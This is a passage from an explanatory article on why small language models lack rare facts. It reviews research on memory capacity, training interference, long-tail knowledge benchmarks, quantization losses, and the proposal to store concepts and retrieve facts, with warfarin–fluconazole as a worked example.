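In their example, each question has ten possible answers, so an exact answer takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and a memory of 160 bits holds 48 answers. If 96 facts share those 160 bits, their formula gives an error rate of at least 26 percent on each. At that minimum rate, about 71 answers are correct, which is more than the 48 that can be stored exactly. With ideal coding, then, crowding makes each fact less reliable without reducing the total number of correct answers. Reaching the minimum error rate requires encoding many facts jointly, which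 ordinary training may never learn to do. If the total falls, something other than crowding must be causing it, and one candidate is interference between facts during training.

Storing too few bits per fact also leads to confident mistakes. Xu and colleagues consider a model that must tell true claims from false ones when true claims are rare and follow no pattern. If the model recognizes every true claim but stores only n bits per fact, it must also accept at least 1 in 2ⁿ false claims. At 3 bits per fact, that is at least one in eight. A more cautious model accepts fewer false claims but also rejects some true ones.

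### Rare examples overwritten by common ones

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied interference by training models on many tasks at once. They began with simple networks and a mixture of 32 artificial prediction problems, some common and some rare. Each problem had several components, or features, that a network could learn. As in the knapsack rule for facts, the networks kept the features with the highest product of frequency and importance, and wider networks also learned lower-ranked features.

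This result came from competition between common and rare problems during training. Each batch of examples changes the network's parameters, and the problems it hasn't yet learned cause the largest changes. A small network never fully learns the common problems, so they keep causing large changes that undo whatever it learned from the last rare example. It then has to start almost from scratch on the next one. A larger network learns the common problems, after which they change the parameters only slightly and its progress on rare ones can accumulate.

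Huang and colleagues separated this effect from frequency by withholding the rare problem for a number of steps and then presenting all the missed examples in one batch, so the total number of examples stayed the same. Narrow networks improved after each batch but lost the improvement before the next, while wide networks lost far less. The longer the gap, the less the narrow networks had learned by the end.

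They then trained language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, into which they inserted two invented tasks. One was to compare two tokens by a hidden order, and the other was modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. Each task had 10,000 possible examples, half of them reserved for testing, so a model that only memorized its training examples would fail. They varied how often the task examples appeared, from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

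Larger models learned much rarer versions of both tasks. Spacing mattered here as well. The researchers kept the overall frequency the same but varied the spacing, from one example in every batch to 100 examples every 100 batches. Longer intervals led to worse results.

Measurements inside the models fit the same explanation. For the parameters most involved in the comparison task, Huang and colleagues measured how closely the direction in which ordinary text pushed them lined up with the direction that would improve the task. A value of 0 means the two directions are unrelated, and 1 or −1 means they lie along the same line. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the value averaged almost exactly 0 and varied by about 0.02, so ordinary text hardly disturbed the task. In the 20-million-parameter model, it averaged 0.10 and varied by 0.09, so ordinary text kept moving the parameters that the task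 depended on.

How far this applies to facts is uncertain. Each example in both tasks helps a model learn the underlying rule, while knowing one museum's founding year barely helps it predict another's. Facts may depend even more on retention, since nothing else in the text helps the model reconstruct them, but Huang and colleagues didn't test this. They also didn't test models trained on very large amounts of text for their size. Their 4-billion-parameter model was trained on at most about 50 tokens per parameter, compared with about 13,000 for LFM3-1.7B.

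### No room, or no lasting learning

A model may therefore lack a rare fact because more valuable information has filled its capacity, or because it kept losing the fact before it could learn it. In the simple networks of Huang and colleagues, these causes are closely linked. Training on common problems permanently displaces a rare feature exactly when that feature is less valuable than the least valuable one the network has kept, so training enforces the cutoff by overwriting.

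Their spacing experiment shows that lack of room isn't the whole explanation. In the knapsack argument, only a fact's overall frequency matters, so the length of the gaps between exposures should make no difference. But a shortage of exposures can't explain why the models of Gu and colleagues learned almost nothing from biographies they had seen hundreds of times.

Whether limited space or too few mentions matters more probably depends on the size of the model. Suppose the most common fact in the example of a billion facts appears a billion times in the training text. The fact at rank 10 million then appears 100 times. A model with 50 million parameters has room for only a million facts, so it runs out of space long before it reaches facts that appear fewer than 100 times. A model with 8 billion parameters has room for 160 million facts, but the rarest of these appears only about six times.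 The model is unlikely to learn many facts from so few mentions, so much of its capacity would go to other things.

If a model drops rare facts because it lacks room, it needs more parameters or less to store. Developers can reduce what it stores by removing facts from the training text or by having the model look them up in an outside source. Repeating a fact in training may still make the model learn it, but only by displacing something else.

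If the model has room but doesn't retain what it learns, developers can mention a rare fact more often, spread the mentions evenly through training, or mark reliable text, as Allen-Zhu and Li did. Huang and colleagues suggest that making a task more frequent may be more efficient than making the model larger. Deleting some facts and repeating others helps whether the model lacks room or fails to retain facts, so the success of Gu and colleagues and of Ye and colleagues doesn't show which problem their models had.

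Repeating a chosen set of facts needn't take much text. By the same estimate of 100 bits per fact, LFM3-1.7B has room for 34 million facts. At about ten tokens per mention, repeating each fact 1,000 times would take 340 billion tokens, or 1.5 percent of the model's training text. But each fact would make up a tiny fraction of that text, and Gu and colleagues' results suggest that below a certain frequency, a model may not learn a fact even after 1,000 exposures.

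## Which facts small models lack

Models learn best the facts that appear most often in their training text, so a small model should be able to name the capital of Norway but answer few questions about small-town museums. Two tests from 2026 check this on released models. Li measured how knowledge of rare facts varies with model size, and Calderon and colleagues separated the facts a model never stored from those it can't recall. Both build on findings from 2023. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, by Kandpal and colleagues, found that accuracy on rare facts rises with the logarithm of model size. *When Not to Trust Language Models*, by Mallen and colleagues, found that models fail on less popular facts that retrieval can supply.

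### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li collected 1,400 questions with short answers that are easy to check. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, but about 82 percent of its questions were easy, no matter how obscure he asked them to be, because a model can't write questions about facts it hasn't learned. Most of the harder ones come from Wikidata (557) and databases of computer scientists (345). The questions about scientists ask for a person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work.

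He then sorted the questions into seven tiers by testing them on six increasingly capable models. The smallest was Qwen 2.5 0.5B, with half a billion parameters, and the strongest was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is not public. The first tier contains questions that the smallest model answered, the second contains those that it missed but the next model answered, and so on up to the seventh, which contains questions that none of the six answered. Each tier had 200 questions before he removed 89 from the whole set as ambiguous or wrong.

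The table gives an example from each tier and the percentage of questions that each of five models answered correctly. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest open model in the study, wrote out intermediate steps before answering.

| Tier | Example | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | DeepSeek V4 Pro 1,600B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital of Norway (Oslo) | 81 | 98 | 97 | 98 | 100 |
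| 2 | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* (Elgar) | 48 | 79 | 96 | 98 | 99 |
| 3 | Founding year of Hunan Normal University (1938) | 9 | 26 | 51 | 64 | 97 |
| 4 | First year of the journal *Cancer* (1948) | 1 | 7 | 26 | 36 | 96 |
| 5 | Founding year of Eliot, a town in Maine (1810) | 1 | 6 | 3 | 15 | 84 |
| 6 | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia (2006) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 46 |
| 7 | Country of Tadekho Hill (Canada) | 1 | 13 | 1 | 8 | 18 |

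A model's overall score is the average of its seven tier scores, and wrong answers count the same as refusals. Li tested 93 open models of 135 million to 1,600 billion parameters and fitted a line to their scores:

score in percent ≈ 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(parameters in billions).

Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to a model's score. The fitted line gives 24 percent for a model with 1 billion parameters and 39 percent for one with 8 billion. Size accounts for 91 percent of the variation in scores across the whole range, but models of similar size can still differ a good deal. Those with 7 to 9 billion parameters score between 34 and 46 percent, a gap that corresponds on the line to a more than fivefold difference in size.

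Between 1 and 8 billion parameters, models improve mostly on the second and third tiers. The third tier separates models best. Models below 1 billion parameters get 3 to 13 percent of it right, while DeepSeek V4 Pro gets 97 percent. A small-town museum's founding year probably belongs in the fifth or sixth tier, where no model small enough for a phone scores well.

When a model scores low in the hardest tiers, most of its correct answers are guesses. Gemma 3 270M, with 268 million parameters, gets 12 percent of the seventh tier right, while the larger Gemma 3 1B gets 1 percent. The 270M model also misses 70 percent of the first tier, so it is very unlikely to know which country Tadekho Hill is in. The scoring makes lucky guesses fairly easy, since naming a scientist's field without further evidence earns half credit.

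Small models often guess when they don't know. Granite 3.3 2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from IBM, answered 88 percent of the fourth-tier questions incorrectly and declined almost none. Training can change this. When GPT-5 nano and mini couldn't answer a question in the three hardest tiers, they gave a wrong answer only 3 to 4 percent of the time and otherwise declined.

### How much of the trend comes from the sorting

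Because Li used models' answers to sort the questions, part of the trend is built into the test. Suppose each model on the ladder correctly answered every question up to its own tier and none beyond it. The half-billion-parameter model would score one-seventh. Kimi K2.5, the fifth model, has about 1 trillion parameters and would score five-sevenths. Scores would therefore rise 57 percentage points over a 2,000-fold increase in size, or about 17 points for each tenfold increase.

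The choice of ladder and the equal tiers would by themselves produce a slope close to the measured 16 points. The same models would have given a different slope with a different mix of easy and hard questions, so the figure doesn't mean that a model ten times larger knows an extra 16 percent of all facts.

The first tier partly reflects what one particular model happened to know. Qwen 2.5 0.5B, whose answers defined the tier, gets 94 percent of it right, while two newer Qwen models with 0.6 and 0.8 billion parameters get only 47 and 46 percent. Sorting by models' answers can also put well-known facts in odd tiers. The year of the Battle of Hastings is in the third tier, apparently because the 7.6-billion-parameter Qwen model on the ladder got it wrong.

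Li also dropped about 15 percent of the candidate questions because a smaller model on the ladder had answered them and a larger one had not. He treats these reversals as a sign that a question is ambiguous, which is often reasonable. But a small model can also answer a question that a larger one can't for other reasons, for example because its developers used different training text. Dropping such questions overstates how consistently larger models can answer what smaller ones can.

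Only five of the 93 models were on the ladder, so the sorting can't explain why the other 88 fall near the same line. Many of those came from other developers, and their scores should have scattered widely if size had little to do with knowledge. The trend also appears on SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of short factual questions, which were chosen without using the ladder. Size accounts for 90 percent of the variation among the ten open models with published SimpleQA scores. Larger models do know more rare facts, but the exact slope and straightness of the line depend on how the test was put together.

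Benjamin and Lawrence reran an earlier version of the analysis for *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (2026) and flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong. These included a quarter of the questions about scientists, because several researchers can share a name. For a question about which country Cape Simpson is in, the expected answer was Greenland, but there are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica. The slope still stayed near 15 points per tenfold increase for every reasonable group of models they tried, including those with up to 30 billion parameters. The fit improved slightly when Li removed the 89 questions that his own later check had flagged.

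### Well-known subjects, little-known dates

Obscurity depends on the fact as well as on its subject. Thousands of texts may mention a famous bridge, but few of them give the year it opened. Li measured the prominence of each Wikidata question's subject by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. For subjects in one to five editions, models correctly answered an average of 30 percent of questions about names and 26 percent of those about years. For subjects in 16 or more, the averages were 73 percent for names but only 47 percent for years.

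Accuracy also depends on the kind of subject. After allowing for prominence, models did about 20 points better than expected on the first year of a journal and 12 points better on the founding year of a university. They did worse than expected on museums (by 10 points), bridges (22) and towns (31). Li suggests that journals do well because citations and catalogues keep repeating their names and dates, while a town's founding year usually appears only in the history section of its encyclopedia article. Each figure comes from only 20 to 60 questions, so the order is more reliable than the exact gaps.

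Scientists follow a similar pattern. Citation counts and a related productivity index together explain only about 35 percent of the variation in how many models recognize a researcher. At least 86 percent of models recognized researchers who had their own Wikipedia page or were connected with a very popular software tool, compared with an average of 34 percent for others with similar citation counts. A distinctive name also helps. Even with citations taken into account, models recognized researchers with common East Asian surnames 23 percent of the time and those with unusual names 45 percent of the time. When several people share a name, a model has more trouble connecting a fact with the right person.

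These results fit a frequency cutoff that applies to each fact separately. Whether a model can give the museum's founding year would depend on how many texts state the year, which may be a small fraction of those that mention the museum. But Li didn't count mentions in any model's training text, so this explanation relies on indirect measures. His averages also include large models. Small models presumably do best on much the same kinds of facts but have a higher cutoff.

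A developer can use these patterns to guess where a small model will fail. The model can probably identify a well-known bridge and name its city, but not give the year it opened. Its answer may still sound confident, because any plausible four-digit number can serve as a year. Across all models, 37 to 47 percent of responses to questions about founding years were wrong answers rather than refusals, compared with under 1 percent for capitals.

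### No clear gain in facts per parameter since 2023

Small models have improved quickly at many tasks, so one might expect a new 3-billion-parameter model to know more than an older model of the same size. In 2024, Xiao and colleagues derived a rate for this kind of improvement, the *Densing Law*, from the test scores of 29 open models. Li describes it as a doubling of ability per parameter about every 3.5 months. If the law held for facts, a new model would know as much as one twice its size released 3.5 months earlier.

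Li tested this on 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. He fitted the equation

score = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀ N + β₂ × months,

where N is the number of parameters in billions and the months count from January 2024. Doubling a model's size adds β₁ × log₁₀ 2 to its score. The Densing Law predicts the same gain from 3.5 months of progress, so β₂ should be

0.149 × 0.301 / 3.5 ≈ 0.0129,

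or about 1.3 percentage points a month. The measured value was 0.0013, a tenth of the prediction. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.0004 to 0.0033, so the gain isn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

The result rules out the pace of the Densing Law but not slow progress. Facts per parameter would double in a little under three years at the measured rate, or in about 13 months at the top of the interval. Leaving out the six models with fewer than 1 billion parameters raises the estimate to 0.0020 a month and brings it close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

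Benjamin and Lawrence tried to overturn this result and could not. The estimate was slightly negative in the earlier version they examined, and it stayed within 0.004 of zero when they allowed for differences between developers, changed the scoring or left out the open models on the ladder. However, they object to Li's description of the law as falsified, because Xiao and colleagues didn't mean it to cover the recall of facts.

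Models of a given size have improved much faster on other tests. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that require reasoning, rose by about 2 points a month, compared with 0.03 on SimpleQA. Some of the gain on GPQA Diamond may come from training on similar questions, since developers know the popular tests well. On Li's factual questions, Llama 3 8B, from 2024, and Qwen 3.5 9B, from 2026, both score 44 percent, even though the newer model could write out its reasoning first.

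Li's evidence does not fully support his conclusion that factual knowledge, unlike reasoning and other skills, does not compress. His sample contains models that developers chose to release, and few of those developers are likely to have prioritized rare facts. Ye and colleagues got a 110-million-parameter model to memorize 1.3 times as many facts from Wikipedia just by changing which facts appeared in its training data and how often. A developer who prioritized facts could therefore probably fit more of them into a small model. But someone choosing between released models shouldn't expect a newer one of the same size to recall many more facts.

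### Never stored or not recalled

Li's questions can't show whether a model lacks a fact or merely fails to recall it. Calderon and colleagues can tell the two apart because they tested encoding and recall separately on WikiProfile, their set of 2,150 Wikipedia facts. Each model answered every question eight times.

The table divides the facts by how four Gemma 3 models and GPT-5 handled them. "Thinking" means writing out intermediate steps before the answer. The columns don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding and because models sometimes worked out facts they had not encoded.

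| Percentage of facts | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not encoded | 85 | 57 | 35 | 23 | 4 |
| Encoded but not recalled, even with thinking | 13 | 29 | 33 | 32 | 12 |
| Encoded and recalled only with thinking | under 1 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 22 |
| Encoded and recalled at once | 1 | 10 | 24 | 36 | 62 |

Most facts that small models can't produce were never stored. Encoding failures account for 87 percent of the facts that the 1-billion-parameter model couldn't produce even with thinking. The share is 66 percent at 4 billion parameters, 52 percent at 12 billion, 42 percent at 27 billion, and about 25 percent in GPT-5.

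These shares depend partly on how the tests are defined. A model passes the encoding test if it succeeds on at least one of two tasks, but it passes the knowledge test only if it answers all four questions correctly. If it had an independent 80 percent chance of success on each task and question, it would pass the encoding test 96 percent of the time and the knowledge test 41 percent of the time. Results for the same fact are not independent, so the gap is smaller in practice, but the definitions still make recall failures look more common.

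This strengthens the finding for small models, because they failed the easier test, and a stricter test of encoding would count even more of their errors as encoding failures. But a small model may have stored a fact in a form that the article's wording doesn't bring out, or it may follow the instructions badly. Calderon and colleagues excluded 10 percent of the facts for the 1-billion-parameter model, mostly because they couldn't grade its answers. These problems may explain some of its 85 percent, but probably not most of it.

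Larger Gemma models also recall more of what they have encoded. The share of encoded facts they recall immediately rises from 6 percent at 1 billion parameters to 24 percent at 4 billion and 47 percent at 27 billion. By this measure, access to stored facts improves considerably with scale. Calderon and colleagues conclude that scale doesn't necessarily improve access, because recall failures remain common in the larger models, but those models also have far more encoded facts to recall. A small model therefore stores fewer facts and recalls a smaller share of them.

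The difference between small and large models is even clearer for obscure facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages they used with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 percent of the obscure facts and 99.5 percent of the popular ones. Of the facts it encoded, it immediately recalled 63 percent of the obscure ones and 85 percent of the popular ones. Popularity affected recall much more than encoding in all 13 models they tested except the three smaller Gemma models. A large model often encodes an obscure fact but can't recall it, while a small model is more likely not to encode it at all.

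The test can't determine whether the small Gemma models lacked room for the missing facts or forgot them between mentions.

### What thinking can recover

Reasoning before answering can help a model recall even simple facts. A model that can't immediately name the venue where Oasis first played may succeed after writing that the band came from Manchester and listing some of the city's clubs. The extra text makes the context more like the training passages that contained the fact.

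Thinking before answering helps models recall facts they have stored much more than facts they haven't. In models trained to think this way, Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that the models had encoded but couldn't recall immediately, and less than 20 percent of those they had not encoded. The encoding test may have missed some of the facts in this second group that were recovered, and the models may have guessed others correctly or inferred them from related facts.

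The Gemma models gained less. Thinking raised the 4-billion-parameter model's share of known facts from about 10 percent to 15 percent, and the 1-billion-parameter model's from 1 percent to 2 percent. Google had not trained these models to think this way, so the researchers instructed them to reason step by step. The three larger models became more likely to produce at least one correct answer in eight attempts, but less likely to be right consistently. Thinking seems to have made their answers more varied without making their recall more reliable.

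Suitable training might help a small model recover more facts. GPT-5-mini, whose size OpenAI doesn't disclose, went from 44 to 67 percent with thinking. If Gemma 3 4B could recover 40 to 65 percent of the facts it has encoded but can't access, it would know about 23 to 32 percent of the full set instead of 15, but it would still lack most of it. Recalling everything it has encoded would bring it to only 43 percent, and the 1-billion-parameter model to 14.

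Li's results are similar. Thinking added an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models with and without it, and helped in 18 of the 30 pairs. The benefit was greatest in the third and fourth tiers and disappeared in the seventh. Some scores fell, apparently because thinking made the models more cautious, so they declined more questions. The average gain is much smaller than the gains on WikiProfile, perhaps because Li's questions include many facts that the models had never stored.

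Reasoning can at best narrow the range for a fact such as the museum's founding year. A model may infer that museums of this kind mostly date from the nineteenth century, but if its parameters don't store the year 1887, it can't work out that year by reasoning. A long chain of reasoning may even make a guess look better founded than it is.

### Facts lost to rounding

A small model can also lose facts after training, when its developers store each parameter in fewer bits. Wang and colleagues measured mild losses, but the model probably loses obscure facts first. *ACE-Compression* similarly finds that long-tail abilities suffer most, though its finding is not limited to facts or to this kind of compression.

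This order plausibly arises because a model's top answers are more likely to be close in probability for facts it saw only a few times. Suppose a model gives Oslo a probability of 99 percent as the capital of Norway. For the museum's founding year, it gives 1887 a probability of 30 percent and 1889 25 percent. Rounding the parameters shifts all these probabilities a little. Oslo stays far ahead, but 1889 may overtake 1887.

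In this example, the model retains some information about the year, because 1887 is still one of its top choices. It might choose correctly on a multiple-choice test, so such a test could miss the damage. Heavier rounding could remove the preference for 1887 altogether, leaving the model no more likely to recall the year than one that had never stored it.

A model rounded to 4 bits may still be the better choice for a device with limited memory. In 4 GB, a phone can hold either 2 billion parameters at 16 bits or 8 billion at 4 bits. On Li's line, the larger model scores almost 10 points higher before rounding, so it would fall behind only if rounding lowered its score by more than that. The experiments on invented biographies give conflicting evidence about whether this could happen. At the rates Allen-Zhu and Li measured, the larger model would still hold about 5.6 billion bits of fact after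 rounding, compared with 4 billion for the smaller one. At the rates Paudel and Sheshappanavar found for rounding after training, it would hold less than 1.6 billion, compared with 3.4 billion.

The milder losses in released models favour the larger one, but this depends on the model and the rounding method. A developer can compare the two versions on questions about obscure facts. For a model of about 8 billion parameters, questions from Li's third and fourth tiers would be the most useful, because a model of that size answers only some of each correctly. Questions about capitals and famous composers would probably show little difference.

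## The argument for storing concepts and looking up facts

A small model will lack most obscure facts however carefully its developers train and shrink it, so they have to choose what it should store instead. One proposal is to use its parameters for *conceptual familiarity*, the ability to identify what kind of thing a term refers to and how it relates to other things. The model would then look up the details.

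### Degrees of familiarity

A model's knowledge of a term can vary in depth. The table shows four levels of this knowledge for the small-town museum and for warfarin, a common drug that slows blood clotting.

| Degree | Warfarin | The museum |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the name | The word belongs in texts about medicine | The name belongs to a place that people visit |
| Knowing its kind | It is a drug that slows clotting | It is a museum of local history |
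| Knowing its relations | The liver breaks it down, too much of it causes bleeding, and other drugs can change its level | It has a founding year, a collection and a town that pays for it |
| Knowing exact values | The enzyme CYP2C9 does most of the work of breaking down its stronger form | It opened in 1887 |

Conceptual familiarity covers the two middle rows. A model that only recognizes a drug's name can use it in a medical sentence but can't explain to a patient what the drug does.

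Writing "the patient took warfarin" correctly requires grammar but no understanding of what warfarin is. Reasoning skill works on any content. For example, a model given the statement that X stops the body from removing Y can infer that Y will build up, even if both names are made up. Conceptual familiarity supplies the premises for this reasoning, here that the body removes drugs and that one drug can interfere with the removal of another. The memorized fact is that fluconazole, an antifungal drug, interferes with the removal of warfarin.

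Concepts and facts overlap. Nobody can deduce from warfarin's name that it slows clotting, so this too is a fact by Li's definition and takes bits to store. Concepts differ from other facts in how much else they explain. Knowing warfarin's effect on clotting helps with questions about surgery, bruises and other drugs, while knowing the museum's founding year helps with little else.

### The argument in four steps

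The case for concepts rests on four claims:

1. Each fact takes up bits of its own, and most facts are seldom needed.
2. A concept helps with many different texts, so they share its cost.
3. A model can fetch a fact that it lacks.
4. To fetch it, the model needs concepts that are already in its parameters, because it has to notice the gap, word the query, judge the result and draw the right inference.

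If all four are true, scarce parameters do more good when they hold concepts.

Ordinary training favours whatever is often useful, but it doesn't account for the model being able to look up facts later. Suppose a 10-bit fact comes up 50 times in the training text. Storing it saves 500 bits of penalty, or 50 for each bit of storage. A concept that takes 10,000 bits and saves half a bit on each of a million predictions also saves 50 per bit, so training treats the two as equally valuable. If the model can later look up the fact nine times out of ten, storing it is worth only a tenth as much. The concept keeps its value and also helps the lookups succeed.

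The argument applies mainly to facts that rarely come up. The capital of Norway comes up so often that looking it up each time would use more resources than storing it, which takes only a few bits.

### Warfarin and fluconazole

Take the question of whether a patient on warfarin can take fluconazole. The combination is risky because fluconazole blocks CYP2C9, the liver enzyme that breaks down warfarin's stronger form. Warfarin then builds up, and the patient may bleed. Doctors who prescribe both usually test the patient's clotting more often and may lower the warfarin dose.

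This is one of many possible interactions. A thousand drugs form 499,500 pairs, and a model would need a separate entry to memorize each one, although any one patient takes only a few of the drugs at once. Wang and colleagues predict in *The Cost of Compression* that once the model's memory is full, further entries will also make the existing ones less reliable.

Enzyme inhibition, the blocking of an enzyme by another substance, explains many of these pairs, and also why grapefruit juice can be dangerous with some cholesterol drugs. Someone who knows this concept can work out many interactions from a much shorter list. If six enzymes break down most drugs, the list needs twelve yes-or-no entries per drug, recording whether each enzyme breaks the drug down and whether the drug blocks that enzyme. A thousand drugs then need 12,000 entries, about a fortieth of the number of pairs. The list misses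 interactions that work in other ways. Aspirin, for example, adds to the bleeding because it also hinders clotting.

Drug leaflets and databases publish this information, so a model can fetch the entries it needs, but it needs concepts at every step. A model that understands enzyme inhibition knows that drugs can change each other's levels, so it can suspect a problem even if it doesn't know this pair. It can then search for how the body removes warfarin and whether fluconazole interferes. If the search returns a page about an antifungal skin cream, the model must know that a cream mostly stays on the skin to recognize that the page may not apply to tablets. If one page names the enzyme that breaks down warfarin and another lists fluconazole among the drugs that block it, the model must combine these facts to conclude that the patient could bleed.

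A model that has memorized a list of dangerous pairs, but hasn't learned what an enzyme does, is better on this question because it answers immediately and without a network connection. It does worse if the doctor lowered the warfarin dose during the fluconazole treatment and the patient asks what happens when the treatment ends. A model that has learned how inhibition works can infer that the enzyme recovers, that warfarin then leaves the body faster, and that the lowered dose may no longer prevent clots. A list of pairs doesn't contain this information. It also lacks any drug that came out after training, and if the model treats a missing pair as safe, it will tell the patient so.

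A model that reasons from the mechanism without looking up the size of the effect will raise false alarms, because many drugs block an enzyme too weakly to matter.

### Karpathy's cognitive core

The best-known proposal of this kind is the cognitive core. In a post on 27 June 2025, Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described it as a model of a few billion parameters that sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability. According to Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core* (2025), he imagined it running all the time on every personal computer.

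He gave his reasons that October in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy thinks pretraining gives a model knowledge and, separately, the internal machinery for solving problems and learning from its input. He wants to keep the machinery and remove much of the knowledge, which he thinks distracts models and makes them worse at tasks unlike anything on the internet. He argued that people memorize badly, which forces them to look for general patterns.

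Karpathy's example was nanochat, a program he had written in an unusual style. He complained that coding models kept misunderstanding it because they remembered too much about the typical ways of doing things (quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, 2025). The anecdote fits his explanation, but a model could make the same mistake by making too little use of the code it was given.

Karpathy guessed that a core with a billion parameters could be very good, and that in 20 years such a model would hold a productive conversation and know when to look something up. When Patel asked why it would need even that many, Karpathy offered only an intuition. He blamed the size of current models on web text, most of which he called garbage. The biography experiments only partly support this, because their junk text slowed learning but took up almost no space in the model.

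Karpathy wanted models to keep some knowledge. He said a model that has to look up everything can't think in its head, so "some basic curriculum needs to be there". He excluded esoteric knowledge but did not otherwise specify the curriculum, and the argument for concepts can be read as a proposal to include conceptual familiarity.

In 2024, Karpathy explained why it is hard to make a model that stores concepts and looks up facts. Demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training text. For example, a textbook teaches enzyme inhibition through particular drugs, so a model trained on its reasoning is also trained on facts about those drugs. He expected models to grow before they shrink, because rewriting the training text into a better form requires capable models. They might replace the textbook's drugs with invented ones and state their properties in the text, so that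 memorizing them wouldn't help a model trained on it.

Karpathy thought that even GPT-2, whose largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, would be a strong model by 2024 standards if it were trained on ideal text, though it might lack some chemistry facts. How well it answered questions about drugs would depend heavily on which facts were missing.

### Goedecke's objections

In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke was excited by the idea but doubted that it would work. The undated post treats Claude Sonnet 4 as current and Karpathy's post as recent, which puts it in mid-2025.

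In support of the idea, he noted that a 3-billion-parameter Gemma model scored about 65 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while GPT-3, which was 58 times larger, scored about 44 percent. He also thought it wasteful to run a question about someone's email through parameters that store the kings of England, when a short search summary could supply such background with far less computation.

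His main concern was that reasoning may depend on background knowledge. People learn a technique from concrete examples and only later apply it generally, so a model without the examples might also lose the technique. Experiments that separate recall from reasoning test this directly.

Reasoning may also need many parameters, regardless of how much the model knows. Goedecke cited research from Anthropic in which questions about dogs activated only a pattern for "dog" in a small model, while a large model also had patterns for broader ideas such as "animal" or "pet". If this holds generally, it is an even bigger problem for the argument about concepts than for Karpathy's argument, because the small model is supposed to store broad concepts.

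*VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) weakens the doubt about reasoning. It describes a 3-billion-parameter model that scored 94.3 percent on a 2026 mathematics competition, level with the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3.2. In recent programming contests, 123 of the model's 128 solutions passed every test on the first submission. These results show that 3 billion parameters are enough for strong reasoning. They don't show whether such reasoning is possible without facts, because the model was built from an ordinary pretrained model that had already learned some.

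On GPQA Diamond, which also demands scientific knowledge, the same model scored 70 percent, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 92 percent. Xu and colleagues propose that reasoning compresses well, while both facts and concepts need broad coverage and therefore many parameters. This would weaken the claim that concepts take few parameters to store. But a GPQA question may require facts, concepts or both, so we can't tell from the score which the model lacked. Size also can't explain the whole gap, because Qwen3.5-4B is only slightly larger and scored 76 percent.

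Goedecke also worried about demand. Small models in 2025 were better than GPT-3.5, but he considered them mostly toys because users could get much better results from a large model over the internet. This may limit how many people want a cognitive core, but a developer who has decided to run a model on a phone still has to choose what to put in it. His claim that a phone can't hold a useful model is also outdated now that a 27-billion-parameter model fits into 3.9 GB.

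### Learning a concept without keeping the examples

Goedecke's point about examples also applies to concepts. If a model can learn what enzyme inhibition is only from examples of many particular drugs, it may need capacity to store those drugs as well as the concept.

The best reply is that a model can learn from an example without keeping it. Huang and colleagues' larger models learned modular addition well enough to solve examples they had never seen, and Morris and colleagues suggested that models start to generalize when they can no longer store each example separately. A model can also keep a few famous examples, such as warfarin, which come up often enough to be worth storing anyway. But unlike modular addition, which has no exceptions, enzyme inhibition has many, so a model may need to keep more examples of it.

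Some subjects also have fewer concepts that cover many cases. *From Models to Microtheories* (2024) condensed a language model's knowledge of a topic into a limited set of statements and measured how many correct answers the set could fully support. The share was generally lower for medical exam questions than for school science, which suggests that medicine relies less on reusable principles and more on isolated facts. Drug interactions are therefore a hard case for the argument, and an assistant for school physics might gain more from storing concepts. Even school science needs both principles and facts, since a model working out that a dropped pencil will fall has to know about gravity and that a pencil is denser than air.

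Familiarity with many names also takes up space. At 2 bits per parameter, a million entities take up 34 million parameters if each needs 60 bits for its name, as estimated earlier, and 7 bits to assign it to one of about a hundred kinds. Adding ten exact values of 10 bits each for every entity raises the total to 84 million. Leaving out the values saves only about 60 percent, because the names account for most of what remains. To save more, the model would have to leave out the rare names too and rely on a search to explain them.

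### What a search requires of the model

A model that can retrieve facts can also retrieve explanations, but it needs some concepts in its parameters to understand them. *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models* (2025) notes that small models struggle with specialist problems that require both knowledge of the field and multi-step procedures, and it has the model retrieve instructions when it needs them. A model could likewise retrieve an article on enzyme inhibition. But the article will mention proteins, doses and the liver, and if the model has to look up each of these, every explanation will introduce more unfamiliar terms. The lookups can end only when the model reaches concepts it already has. This argument doesn't show how many concepts the model must store.

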